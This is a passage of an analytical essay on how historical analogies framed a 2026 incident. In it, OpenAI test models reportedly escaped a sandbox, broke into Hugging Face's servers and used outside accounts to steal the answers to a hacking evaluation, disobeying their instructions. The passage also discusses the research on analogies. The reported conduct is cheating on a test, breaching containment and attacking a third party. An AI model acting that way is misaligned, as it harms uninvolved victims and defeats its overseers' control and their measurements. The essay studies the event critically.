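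Hugging Face mentioned neither case. It wrote that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. People also compare an event with a prediction when they call it a cyber Pearl Harbor, but the "agentic attacker" forecast did not specify an enemy. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* mentioned state hackers and criminals only as groups that were starting to build such tools.

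One likely reason for the restraint is that few people were paying attention. In the newsletter post *OpenAI's Lab Leak*, mtslive found no posts about the disclosure from Hugging Face's main account or its founders for several days, and two much-discussed AI models came out on 16 and 17 July. A website for AI developers is also a less obvious target for a hostile government than the Pentagon's computers, and little connected the intrusion with any particular country, whereas the Gulf crisis had made Iraq a suspect in 1998.

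People who did notice the disclosure mostly argued about the limits on American AI models. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the intruder's records with leading American models, but the models' safety rules blocked the requests because the records looked like an attack. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, responded that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do was "only making ourselves less competitive". This is the reasoning of a Sputnik moment, though Sacks did not use the term. Because a Chinese model had helped the victim, people may have found it harder to imagine China as the culprit.

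Calling the attacker "autonomous" may also have made it seem less urgent to ask who had sent the AI agent, because readers could regard the agent itself as the attacker.

None of this shows that people had become more careful about attribution since 1998. The Pentagon was still worried about Iraq more than two weeks after the first intrusions, whereas OpenAI came forward within five days of the disclosure. If OpenAI had waited a month, somebody might well have accused China.

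### What OpenAI's statement settled

OpenAI (2026) said that during an internal test of hacking ability, two of its models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and the other was a research prototype. The company had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

This settled who was responsible, which Hugging Face's own investigation had not done. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the Chinese model explained some technical details but did not identify the culprit. Hugging Face learned only that week that it was OpenAI, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

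The models' intent was harder to settle. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. mtslive noted that outsiders could not judge how far the models had strayed without knowing their instructions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the test instructions required them to use only the intended method, so they disobeyed. But the instructions did not specify that method, and a model could fail for guessing wrong, so cheating was an attractive way to get a good score.

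Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, added that OpenAI might not have given some of the models any alignment training, meaning training to behave as their makers intend. If so, the incident is poor evidence that such training fails.

A few people suspected a publicity stunt. Kahn and Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the admission was also a "subtle brag" about the models' abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company had paused training after the incident. Alexander thinks a company would be very unlikely to invent a story that made it pause training.

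Most American commentators accepted that OpenAI had not meant to attack anyone. They had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own mistake, as people had relied on the United States' account after the Belgrade bombing. But OpenAI also asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behavior and publish their findings.

### The Morris worm and the lab leak

Once people knew where the intrusion had come from, they began to look for earlier experiments that had got loose. On 5 August Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, called the intrusion a "watershed moment" comparable to the Morris worm, according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026).

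On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread far faster than he had planned, and within hours it had reached some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. Administrators at several universities, many of them strangers to one another, worked out a defence overnight. Soon afterwards Carnegie Mellon University became home to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which was meant to coordinate responses to future incidents.

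The comparison predated the intrusion by months. *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat* (Edwards, 2026), a February article about a social network for AI agents, opened with the worm.

Joyce was mainly comparing the importance of the two events. Jamison (2026) reports in *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* that Joyce said organizations might need to rethink how they patch internet-connected systems, because AI shortens the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when it is exploited. This advice is sensible, but any demonstration that AI agents can hack would support it equally well.

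*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, relies more on the details of the 1988 worm. It treats the worm as a lucky accident because it exposed weaknesses without an enemy exploiting them. The essay recommends a network of people who can respond quickly when AI agents cause trouble, and warns against banning whole categories of experiments.

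The history in the essay gives some reason to doubt that this could work quickly. CERT began with four part-time workers, and much of the world still had no response teams when the Melissa virus struck in 1999. A study by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, which the essay cites, found that the main obstacle was establishing trust between people who did not know one another. The essay puts the whole effort at about 15 years and acknowledges that nobody has that long now. It wrongly says that the truth about Hugging Face came out weeks later at a conference, but the victim did have to wait for the culprit to come forward.

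The Morris comparison implies more fault than the people who used it alleged. A Cornell commission found that Morris probably had not intended the chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences, and a court convicted him of a felony. Applied to 2026, the comparison would suggest asking whether OpenAI or its staff had broken the law. The foundation does not ask this, and Joyce is not reported to have asked it. Nate Soares, who heads a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, joked that the episode was "GPT's first felony", which attributed the crime to the model rather than to OpenAI or its staff.

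The comparison is also weak because the incidents differ in scale. Morris's worm disabled thousands of computers, while OpenAI reported one serious break-in, at Hugging Face, and the use of four accounts on other services along the way.

mtslive used a different comparison on 22 July, calling the incident a lab leak. The phrase is best known from the dispute over whether the virus behind covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. It puts the fault on the laboratory, and suggests better containment and more outside inspection. The post mostly leaves the comparison in its title, but it does quote Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who wanted the government to be able to see how companies use models internally. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model to the public would have missed the prototype.

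The comparison also fits the type of research, since OpenAI had weakened the models' restraints to study how dangerous they could be. Beth Barnes of METR defended such tests on the grounds that the public needs to know what the most capable models can do, and virologists defend risky experiments in a similar way. But a virus that has infected people cannot be recalled, whereas OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Another difference is that OpenAI admitted its role.

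### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

Kahn and Forlini reported on 22 July that some AI security experts had been waiting for a "Three Mile Island for AI", an accident frightening enough to make politicians act. The partial meltdown at the American nuclear plant in 1979 had that effect, and regulators then tightened the rules for reactors. On this view, the industry is at fault for running dangerous systems without adequate controls, governments are at fault for letting it, and the remedy is binding regulation.

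Kahn and Forlini asked whether the intrusion was that accident but did not claim it was. Because their comparison was political, it depended on a public reaction that had not yet happened, and readers could learn little from it about what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more specific lesson from Three Mile Island in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that in some complex systems, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread too quickly for the operators to stop them. He called the resulting accidents normal because even a perfectly managed plant of this kind will sometimes have a serious one, so it makes little sense to blame the operator. Perrow concluded that society might have to redesign some of these technologies or give them up.

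The Foundation for American Innovation agrees with Perrow's diagnosis but not his remedy. It argues that society can decide that occasional accidents are preferable to rebuilding a technology from scratch, and can learn from each failure. The argument is fair if the accidents stay small, but Perrow was worried about systems in which they might not.

The intrusion may not have been a normal accident in Perrow's sense. The computer scientist Cal Newport cites a Financial Times report that someone had warned OpenAI its training methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". Early tests had shown that OpenAI lacked the right safeguards, and its staff were reportedly unsurprised by the break-in. If that report is correct, better management might have prevented the accident, and Perrow's theory would not excuse OpenAI. Supporting the theory would require evidence that the accident would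 probably have happened even with competent precautions.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, offers some evidence of that kind when she writes that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent one (Toner, 2026). But knowing that accidents are likely is also a reason to take more care when testing hacking ability.

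### Storms, bombs and warning shots

Other comparisons were about what might come next. George Franco, a retired special forces officer, published *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* in Small Wars Journal on 3 September 2026. The title borrows from *The Gathering Storm*, Winston Churchill's account of the years before the Second World War, when he was warning about Germany. Franco names Churchill only once, to say that every citizen now has a duty to fulfil.

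He proposes training volunteers, stockpiling food and medicine, protecting power plants, and restricting the most dangerous AI tools to people who have passed background checks. Some of the most sensitive work would need two people's approval, as a missile launch does. He says little about who was at fault in July and focuses on future threats, including terrorists, criminals, and states such as China and Russia. He also mentions Anthropic's report on the Chinese group. State attackers, absent from the guesses made in July, thus returned to the discussion after everyone knew that no state was responsible for the intrusion.

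Most of Franco's proposals make sense without the comparison with Churchill. Spare generators, for example, would help a town in a hurricane as well as in an attack. The comparison also implies that an enemy is already preparing, and an American company's accident is not evidence of that.

Alexander used Pearl Harbor to answer the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thought was reassured by the limited damage. He wrote that if the first Japanese bomb had hit an empty part of a battleship and killed nobody, it would have been foolish to conclude that the attack wasn't so bad. He made the same point in Astral Codex Ten about the first symptom of a cancer and the first light rain from a hurricane.

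The Pearl Harbor example works as a reply to Cowen, because one mild case is weak evidence that later cases will be mild. But it also assumes that more bombs are coming. Sailors at Pearl Harbor could see the other aircraft, whereas Alexander's forecast about AI rests only on the steady improvement of models since 2017.

The most popular description was "warning shot", which in discussions of AI means an incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act on it. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, used the term within a day of OpenAI's statement. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) followed on 28 July. According to Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026), even OpenAI was calling the incident a warning shot to the world by late August.

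People who agree on the phrase can still disagree about the danger. Wallich was concerned about models that choose actions nobody wanted. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, told Axios that companies should be able to detect an AI in their networks and shut it down quickly. That would be good advice even if every AI attacker were following a human's instructions.

### Critics of the word "rogue"

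Several commentators thought that the news coverage had blamed the wrong party. Desai argued in early autumn that only humans go rogue, and that the word "rogue" makes it seem as if the companies could have done little. He drew a comparison with *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military computer treats nuclear war as a game and nearly starts a real war. He wrote that software with a goal and no clear limits will try every available way of reaching that goal, so the fault lies with the people who failed to set limits, and the remedy is to set them.

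Desai uses the film to illustrate a problem that computer scientists have known about for decades. His argument does not depend on the film, which cannot show how likely anything is because a screenwriter decided what would happen. The Associated Press, which Newport quotes, joked that the director of *The Terminator* had warned everyone. The machines in that film want to destroy humanity, so the joke suggests malice, whereas Desai sees a badly specified task.

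Newport blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness". He argued that the test was meant to see whether AI systems could break into things, so it was not very surprising that they did. FlowingData's *OpenAI accidentally makes attack bots* (2026) called the incident negligence. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, said in SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that the incident was more about the controls around the models than about models going rogue. He wanted security boundaries outside the model, where it could not override them.

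After a later incident involving users of the code-sharing site GitHub, the AI researcher Kate Crawford described a "shell game" in which designer, deployer and customer each say that it isn't yet clear who is responsible. She calls this "accountability laundering" (Fortune, 2026). Talk of rogue AI makes such evasion easier because it allows people to blame the AI as well, which cannot be sued.

The critics are right about responsibility, but some of them take too much comfort from that. Newport told readers outside cybersecurity that they had little to worry about. A commenter replied that a capable system pursuing a narrow goal can do great harm without malice. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained more generally that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

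Carelessness at OpenAI and disobedience by its models could both have contributed to the intrusion. If the models broke their instructions, as Alexander reports, better containment would have protected Hugging Face but would not have made the models more obedient. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI systems for their developers, emphasized the problem of disobedience when he said that society does not know how to build such agents "fully safely".

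### Did any comparison affect policy?

A comparison can have influenced a political response only if it came first. It should also favour the same remedy.

| Comparison | Date in 2026 | Who is at fault | Favoured remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Before the intrusion, and 22 July | The industry and lax governments | Binding safety rules |
| Lab leak | 22 July | The laboratory | Oversight of models used internally |
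| Morris worm | 5 and 17 August | A careless experimenter | Better patching, emergency response teams |
| Normal accident | 17 August | The complexity of the system | For Perrow, redesign; for the foundation, better response |
| Gathering storm | 3 September | Mainly future attackers | Civil defence, restricted access |
| *WarGames* | 6 October | The companies | Clear limits on what agents may do |

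By 22 July, in one of the first political responses, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was calling for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of incidents and international cooperation. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

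Casar's demands match the lesson of Three Mile Island, but he was calling for AI regulation before the intrusion, and in the post that Kahn and Forlini quote he doesn't compare the intrusion to anything. Lieu and Moran cited the intrusion itself as an example. A kill switch makes most sense to someone who thinks the models escaped control, so their bill is closer to the "rogue" reading than to any event in the table. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so they may already have had the idea, as Carl Elliott and his staff already had their education plans when Sputnik was launched.

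More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies later signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request, as Astral Codex Ten quotes it, contains no historical comparison. Altman said the incident was the first he had felt "viscerally", and that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Direct experience seems to have moved him more than any precedent did.

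Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that the intrusion by itself would lead to regulation. He thought it mattered because it came a few months after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its ability to find weaknesses in software. Trump had already ordered a voluntary scheme in June to test new models before release, and the White House was reviewing a proposal for an industry standards body before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved.

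The models that broke into Hugging Face were American and closed, but the strongest disagreement over policy concerned open-weight models. Most people kept the view they had held before 21 July. Delangue, whose business depends on open-weight models, said the incident proved that defenders needed them. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted the government to support American ones so that the next victim would not have to rely on China's. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead, and thought they would then owe the public more protection from cyberattacks. Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep told SC Media UK that the timing could push American policymakers toward broader restrictions, especially given their worries about open models from China.

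## Experiments on analogies, and methods for checking them

Historians still disagree about how much the Manchuria analogy influenced Truman in June 1950, because nobody can rerun his decision without it. Psychologists can test the effect of analogies on a small scale by giving two groups of people the same invented crisis, changing only the past event it calls to mind, and comparing what the groups recommend.

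### Irrelevant details

Thomas Gilovich reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 42 political science undergraduates how the United States should respond when a large totalitarian state threatened a small democratic neighbour. Some read a version with details borrowed from the Second World War, in which refugees fled in railway boxcars, officials met in Winston Churchill Hall, and the expected invasion was called a "Blitzkrieg". In another version, the refugees fled in small boats, the hall was named after Dean Rusk, and the invasion was called a "Quickstrike". These details had no bearing on whether to intervene, but students who read the Second World War version recommended a more interventionist policy.

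The two groups gave similar answers when Gilovich asked how closely the crisis resembled each war. The students apparently didn't know that the details had swayed them. If officials are also influenced without knowing it, their minutes and memoirs will not show it, and a historian who counts the analogies they mention will miss some of the effect.

A study of 42 students is too small to measure the size of the effect precisely. But Gilovich found something similar among people with professional experience. He had 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rate invented players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

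### Recalling a case and using it

In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour, and rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read a story about a general who could not send his whole army to a fortress down one mined road, so he sent small groups down many roads at once.

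In this study and their 1983 work, roughly 10% of students solved the puzzle without the story and 30% after reading it. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about 75% solved it. Most students could therefore use the analogy, but fewer than half of those thought of it without a hint, although they had read the story minutes earlier.

An official who knows all about the *Yinhe* may likewise fail to think of it when a report arrives about another Chinese ship. A colleague could make a large difference just by mentioning it. A hint can also do harm, as when a senator says "Pearl Harbor" on television and tells millions of people which story to apply. Gick and Holyoak's 1983 experiments suggest one way to improve recall. Students who had compared two stories with the same underlying solution were more likely to use it on the puzzle without a hint.

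### If Saddam is Hitler

On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began, Spellman and Holyoak asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler, and then to find the best match in the Second World War for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush (*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, 1992).

Many of the students knew too little history to do the matching, and 41 gave no match for Bush, the United States or both. Spellman and Holyoak focused on 42 students who gave usable answers.

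| | United States matched to wartime America | United States matched to Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush matched to Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush matched to Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Thirty-four of the 42 students (81%) matched the leader and his country to another leader and that leader's own country. The students' match for the United States also affected their matches for other countries. Of those who matched the United States to wartime America and found a match for Saudi Arabia, half matched Saudi Arabia to Britain. None of those who matched the United States to Britain did so.

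In a follow-up experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War. All four were accurate but emphasized different people and countries. Two favoured a mismatched pair, such as Churchill with the United States. The histories changed the answers, but 88% of the 50 students with usable answers still chose a leader and country that matched.

Once people match one actor to a figure in a remembered story, they tend to match the others too. Which version of the story they choose can depend on what a few sentences emphasize. The two versions have different implications because Churchill's Britain fought from early on, while Roosevelt's America supplied weapons and stayed out of the war until Japan attacked it.

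Spellman and Holyoak also wrote that it was no great exaggeration to say that the United States had gone to war over an analogy. Their experiments do not test that claim, because they told the students to assume that Saddam was Hitler. The results concern how people use an analogy once they have it, not whether it makes them want a war.

### Persuading the public

More recent experiments test whether a leader gains support by citing history. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three surveys with a total of 4,444 Americans. Respondents read about a crisis in 2030, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and about the president's response. In some versions, the president justified the response with a historical analogy, such as Munich for the Taiwan crisis.

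On average, the analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It raised favourable views of the president's traits, such as competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points. Comparisons to Vietnam and to the American war in the Philippines had no clear effect. Both were arguments against overthrowing Iran's government, but the president chose a limited strike on nuclear sites.

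The 7.4 points come from a comparison with a president who gave no reason. In the third survey, some respondents read that defence and diplomatic experts had reached the same conclusion about China, and citing those experts worked about as well as citing Munich. Citing a gut feeling worked less well. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), adds that the other justifications persuaded people through similar mechanisms. Munich seems to have helped mainly by providing a reason, and other respectable reasons would have worked as well.

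Analogies had less effect in a study of a real war. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) used excerpts from speeches by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who chose precedents to suit each audience. Americans read about Pearl Harbor and September 11, Britons about the Second World War, and Germans and Israelis about the Holocaust. The excerpts stirred emotions in all four countries but raised support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel, where people thought their government was doing too little.

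One possible explanation is that most people already had a view of the war in Ukraine, but nobody had one of an invented crisis set in 2030. If so, analogies should be most persuasive in the first hours after an ambiguous attack. Neither study tested this, because participants in both knew who had attacked whom.

### Blaming the usual suspect

Experiments on cyberattacks address attribution more directly. Gomez (2019), in *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations*, gave online volunteers a scenario loosely based on China's disputes with its Southeast Asian neighbours. The volunteers learned how often states are behind cyber operations in general and how accurate investigators are when they name a culprit, then estimated the probability that the suspected country was responsible.

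Gomez notes that, by Bayes' theorem, the answer should have been below 14.3%. Many people are surprised that the figure is so low when the investigators are good. Suppose that states carry out 4% of attacks and investigators are right 80% of the time (invented figures that happen to give the same result). In 1,000 attacks, investigators would correctly blame a state for 32 of the 40 that states carried out, and wrongly blame a state for 192 of the other 960. Only 32 of the 224 accusations, or 14.3%, would be right, and the figure for any particular state would be lower still.

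In a blog post about the study, Gomez explains that participants gave higher estimates if the suspect had a record of belligerence, even when other information pointed the other way. They also gave higher estimates if they read about the investigators' accuracy before they read the base rate. Officials who hear whom their analysts blame before they hear how rare such attacks are could make the same mistake.

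A country's past conduct is evidence about what it might do now, so it is reasonable to suspect a belligerent state more than a peaceful one. But the participants gave the country's reputation too much weight. *Past behavior and future judgements* (Gomez, 2019) describes this pattern as "seizing and freezing", which means grabbing the first plausible answer and holding on to it.

Other researchers have found similar effects. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* reports that when the culprit is uncertain, people give the benefit of the doubt to a rival country less often than to an ally. Ryan Shandler and his collaborators surveyed 2,025 people for the study, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). The Georgia Tech piece also mentions a supposed cyberattack on a Florida water plant that was really an employee's mistake. In *Fear over facts*, Dor, Shandler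 and colleagues (2024) had by chance surveyed Israelis just before a cyberattack on a hospital, and they surveyed them again afterwards. How threatened people felt depended on their earlier beliefs about cyberattacks.

These studies show what happens when people remember the suspect's past, which is simpler and probably more common than comparing an attack with a famous event such as Pearl Harbor. None of them asked people to make that kind of comparison.

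### From students to presidents

A president differs from a student volunteer in ways that could make analogies either more or less powerful. Presidents know more history, and Jervis expected that knowing many events would weaken the influence of any one of them. They also have advisers who may object, as George Ball did. But a president may have lived through the source event, has far more at stake, and often has to decide while tired and short of time.

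Expertise alone seems to offer little protection. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found the experts little better. Blair and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer showing that experiments on the public usually give similar results when repeated on elites, so it is reasonable to expect leaders to have the same weaknesses as students, though perhaps to a different degree.

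In experiments on analogies, the experimenter nearly always supplies the analogy, so the results are weak evidence of which event a president would recall unprompted or how often an analogy changes a real decision. Surveys of the public are better evidence about the public itself, whose support leaders need.

### Neustadt and May's method

Richard Neustadt had advised presidents, and he and Ernest May taught a course at Harvard on using history in government. Their 1986 book *Thinking in Time* turns the course into short exercises for busy officials. They expected only modest improvement and wanted methods that someone could use on the back of an envelope.

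The official sorts what people are saying about the present event into three columns labeled Known, Unclear and Presumed. A presumption is something people treat as true without having established it. The official does this sorting before anyone discusses history, because an analogy influences people largely by adding presumptions that feel like knowledge.

Next, the official lists how each past event that anyone has mentioned resembles the present and how it differs, without trying to find the best match. Neustadt and May thought that even a quick list would stop people from adopting an analogy whole and would show them which features of the present had brought it to mind.

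The official then tests the presumptions. One way is to ask colleagues what odds they would give on each, since people who all call an outcome "possible" may have very different odds in mind. Another is to ask what new fact, if it arrived by a certain date, would change their minds. Neustadt and May called this "Alexander's question", after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who raised it during the American swine flu scare of 1976.

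### The swine flu program of 1976

In early February 1976 a 19-year-old soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratory tests found a type of swine flu in samples from him and other soldiers. Scientists believed that a related virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed more than half a million Americans. Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, writes that "the specter of 1918 loomed large" when officials considered what to do.

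Some theories of the time made the threat look greater. Many specialists thought that pandemics occurred about every 11 years and that old strains returned after a few decades. The last pandemic had been in 1968, so another seemed nearly due. Later evidence refuted the theory of regular cycles.

In March David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population, and President Gerald Ford announced the program on 24 March. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and in December the government suspended the program after reports that some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal.

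Neustadt and May's first exercise would have separated several questions that people conflated when they recalled 1918. Officials knew that a new virus had passed from person to person at Fort Dix and killed one man. It was unclear whether the virus had spread elsewhere. Officials presumed it would return in the autumn, and many feared that a relative of the 1918 virus would be as deadly.

The 1976 outbreak resembled 1918 in the type of virus, the army camp and the death of a healthy young man. The differences were at least as important. Doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many people in 1918, and manufacturers could make a vaccine. The 1918 disease had also spread around the world, but in the spring of 1976 nobody could find an outbreak of the new virus beyond the base.

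Alexander, who sat on the committee that advised Sencer, wanted to know what evidence would justify going from making the vaccine to injecting it. If the answer was an outbreak somewhere else, the government could make the vaccine, store it and wait. Sencer's recommendation treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision.

The case against waiting was serious. Influenza spreads quickly, a national vaccination campaign takes months, and people need about two weeks after an injection to build up protection. If a pandemic had come, the officials who had kept the vaccine in warehouses would have deserved much of the blame. Alexander's question could not have settled whether to wait, but to answer it, officials would have had to say how long they could safely wait and what they were waiting for. As it was, they had no agreed reason to stop when summer passed without an outbreak.

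### The method applied to 16 July 2026

Hugging Face wrote its disclosure of 16 July 2026 carefully, so most of it is easy to sort.

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious dataset ran code on the company's servers | Who was running the agents | Somebody meant to attack the company |
| AI agents took many thousands of actions | Which model drove them | It was a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one |
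| They reached some internal datasets and credentials | Whether they had reached customers' or partners' data | No usage policy bound the attacker |

The company had marked most of the Unclear column itself, but the presumptions are harder to spot. Security reports ordinarily use the word "attacker", so a reader can easily miss that it implies intent. The culprit turned out to be OpenAI, which has its own usage policies.

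The obvious recent precedent was the Chinese group that used Claude for spying in 2025. In both cases AI agents did most of the work and collected credentials. But Hugging Face lacked the kind of evidence that had pointed to a state in 2025. Anthropic had been able to study the accounts instructing Claude, and the group had pursued about 30 organizations. Hugging Face had only the traces left on its own machines and knew of no other victims.

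A list comparing these agents with the Morris worm would have been no more conclusive. The worm spread indiscriminately, whereas the agents had worked their way deeper into one company. But anyone who wrote the list would have had to consider that the agents might be an experiment that got loose.

Alexander's question would have been the most useful of the exercises. It would have led Hugging Face to ask what facts could persuade it that nobody had meant to attack it. One such fact would be that the agents had gone for the answers to a test of hacking skill, which are worth little to a spy or a thief. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to search for signs of what the agents were trying to get. It could also have asked the few companies able to build such agents whether any had been running a test that weekend.

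All this would have been much harder to write before OpenAI's statement of 21 July. People using the method must list their presumptions, but they can still miss one that everybody in the room shares.

### Objections to lists

Joseph Stieb, a historian at the US Naval War College, doubts that officials should look for lessons in history at all. In *History Has No Lessons for You* (2024), he argues that specific lessons seldom fit new cases, and lessons general enough to fit are usually too banal to help. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the lesson of Munich was to act early and the lesson of Vietnam was to stay out. Both lessons had some truth in them, so neither was much use.

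One of Stieb's own examples shows how listing differences can help. After the 2007 troop increase in Iraq helped reduce violence there, American commanders argued for a similar approach in Afghanistan. Stieb points out that Iraq's insurgency was urban, while Afghanistan's was rural and scattered and had a safe haven across the border. He adds that the Afghan government was even weaker than Iraq's. Anyone who had listed these differences would have had reason to hesitate. Stieb's objection still applies to the next step, because a list does not show which differences matter. To judge that, officials need an explanation of why the extra troops helped in Iraq.

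A list made by one person, or by a group that already agrees, may also just repeat what they already think. Garfinkle (2001), in *How to Learn Lessons from History*, recommends assigning someone to argue the other side. He cites Kosovo as a failure, where he thinks American officials reasoned from Bosnia and were shocked when Serbia held out through 78 days of bombing. But appointing a critic doesn't guarantee that leaders will be persuaded, since Johnson had a determined critic in George Ball and expanded the Vietnam War anyway.

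### Structured analogies

Neustadt and May supported their method with case histories, which they chose knowing how each had ended. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a different method by counting correct predictions. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), an expert reads a description of a conflict, lists similar past cases, rates how similar each one is, and says which of the possible outcomes each case suggests. Someone else then works out the forecast from these answers, for instance by taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating, so the expert cannot list cases and then forecast from a hunch.

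One study asked people to predict what the parties in eight real conflicts would decide. Choosing at random among the outcomes offered would have been right about 28% of the time.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | About 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| The same, for experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

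The improvement from 32% to 46% is large for such a simple procedure, but more than half of the forecasts were still wrong. The 60% figure is harder to interpret, because experts who could name several cases and had been involved in one may simply have understood the conflict better. Working together did not help, which counts against the idea that a committee will correct its members' analogies.

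Experts' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that when experts used unaided judgment, 28% of their 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of their 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the high-confidence forecasts were more accurate.

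Role-playing did better than analogies. For his thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2021), Green had students play the parties to each conflict and used their decisions as the forecasts. These forecasts were right 62% of the time, while 21 game theorists did about as badly as the unaided experts. Perhaps acting out a dispute makes people respond to the other side's moves, which someone thinking alone about a past case can easily neglect.

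These tests were very different from a crisis. The eight conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute and a company takeover, and the experts had time to think. They also knew who the parties were and chose from a short list of possible outcomes. After an ambiguous attack, the main uncertainty may be who the other party is, and the true explanation may be one that nobody has considered.

There seems to be no controlled test of Neustadt and May's exercises. The case for using them is that they take little effort and address errors found in experiments, such as failing to recall a useful case or giving too much weight to the first thing one hears. A trial would not be difficult, because governments already run crisis exercises, as the Pentagon did with Eligible Receiver in 1997, and could have half the teams fill in the columns before deciding whom to blame.

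## Which analogies would frame a serious AI incident, and with what effects

Nobody knows which past event people would think of after an AI incident much worse than the Hugging Face intrusion. The table lists the most likely candidates and what people who relied on each would tend to believe.

| Past event | Presumed author | Who is at fault | Remedy | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | A rival state | The attacker, and officials who missed the signs | Retaliation and mobilization | Attacking a state over an accident or a crime |
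| September 11 | A terrorist network | The attackers, and agencies that failed to act on warnings | A long campaign and more surveillance | Fighting groups and states that were not involved |
| Sputnik | A rival that is ahead | Complacent leaders at home | More money and faster development | Speeding up when the trouble was poor safety |
| Three Mile Island | A careless company | The company and its regulator | Stricter national rules | Overlooking a real attacker |
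| Chernobyl | A reckless, secretive operator | The operator and the state behind it | International rules, or no new plants | Mistaking ignorance for a cover-up |
| *Hindenburg* | Nobody, because the technology failed | Whoever chose a dangerous design | Giving up the technology | Giving up something engineers could make safe |
| Second Tonkin report | Perhaps nobody | Officials who acted too soon | Waiting and checking | Waiting during a real attack |

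People do not always read these events in the usual way. In 1962 Robert Kennedy used Pearl Harbor to argue against an attack.

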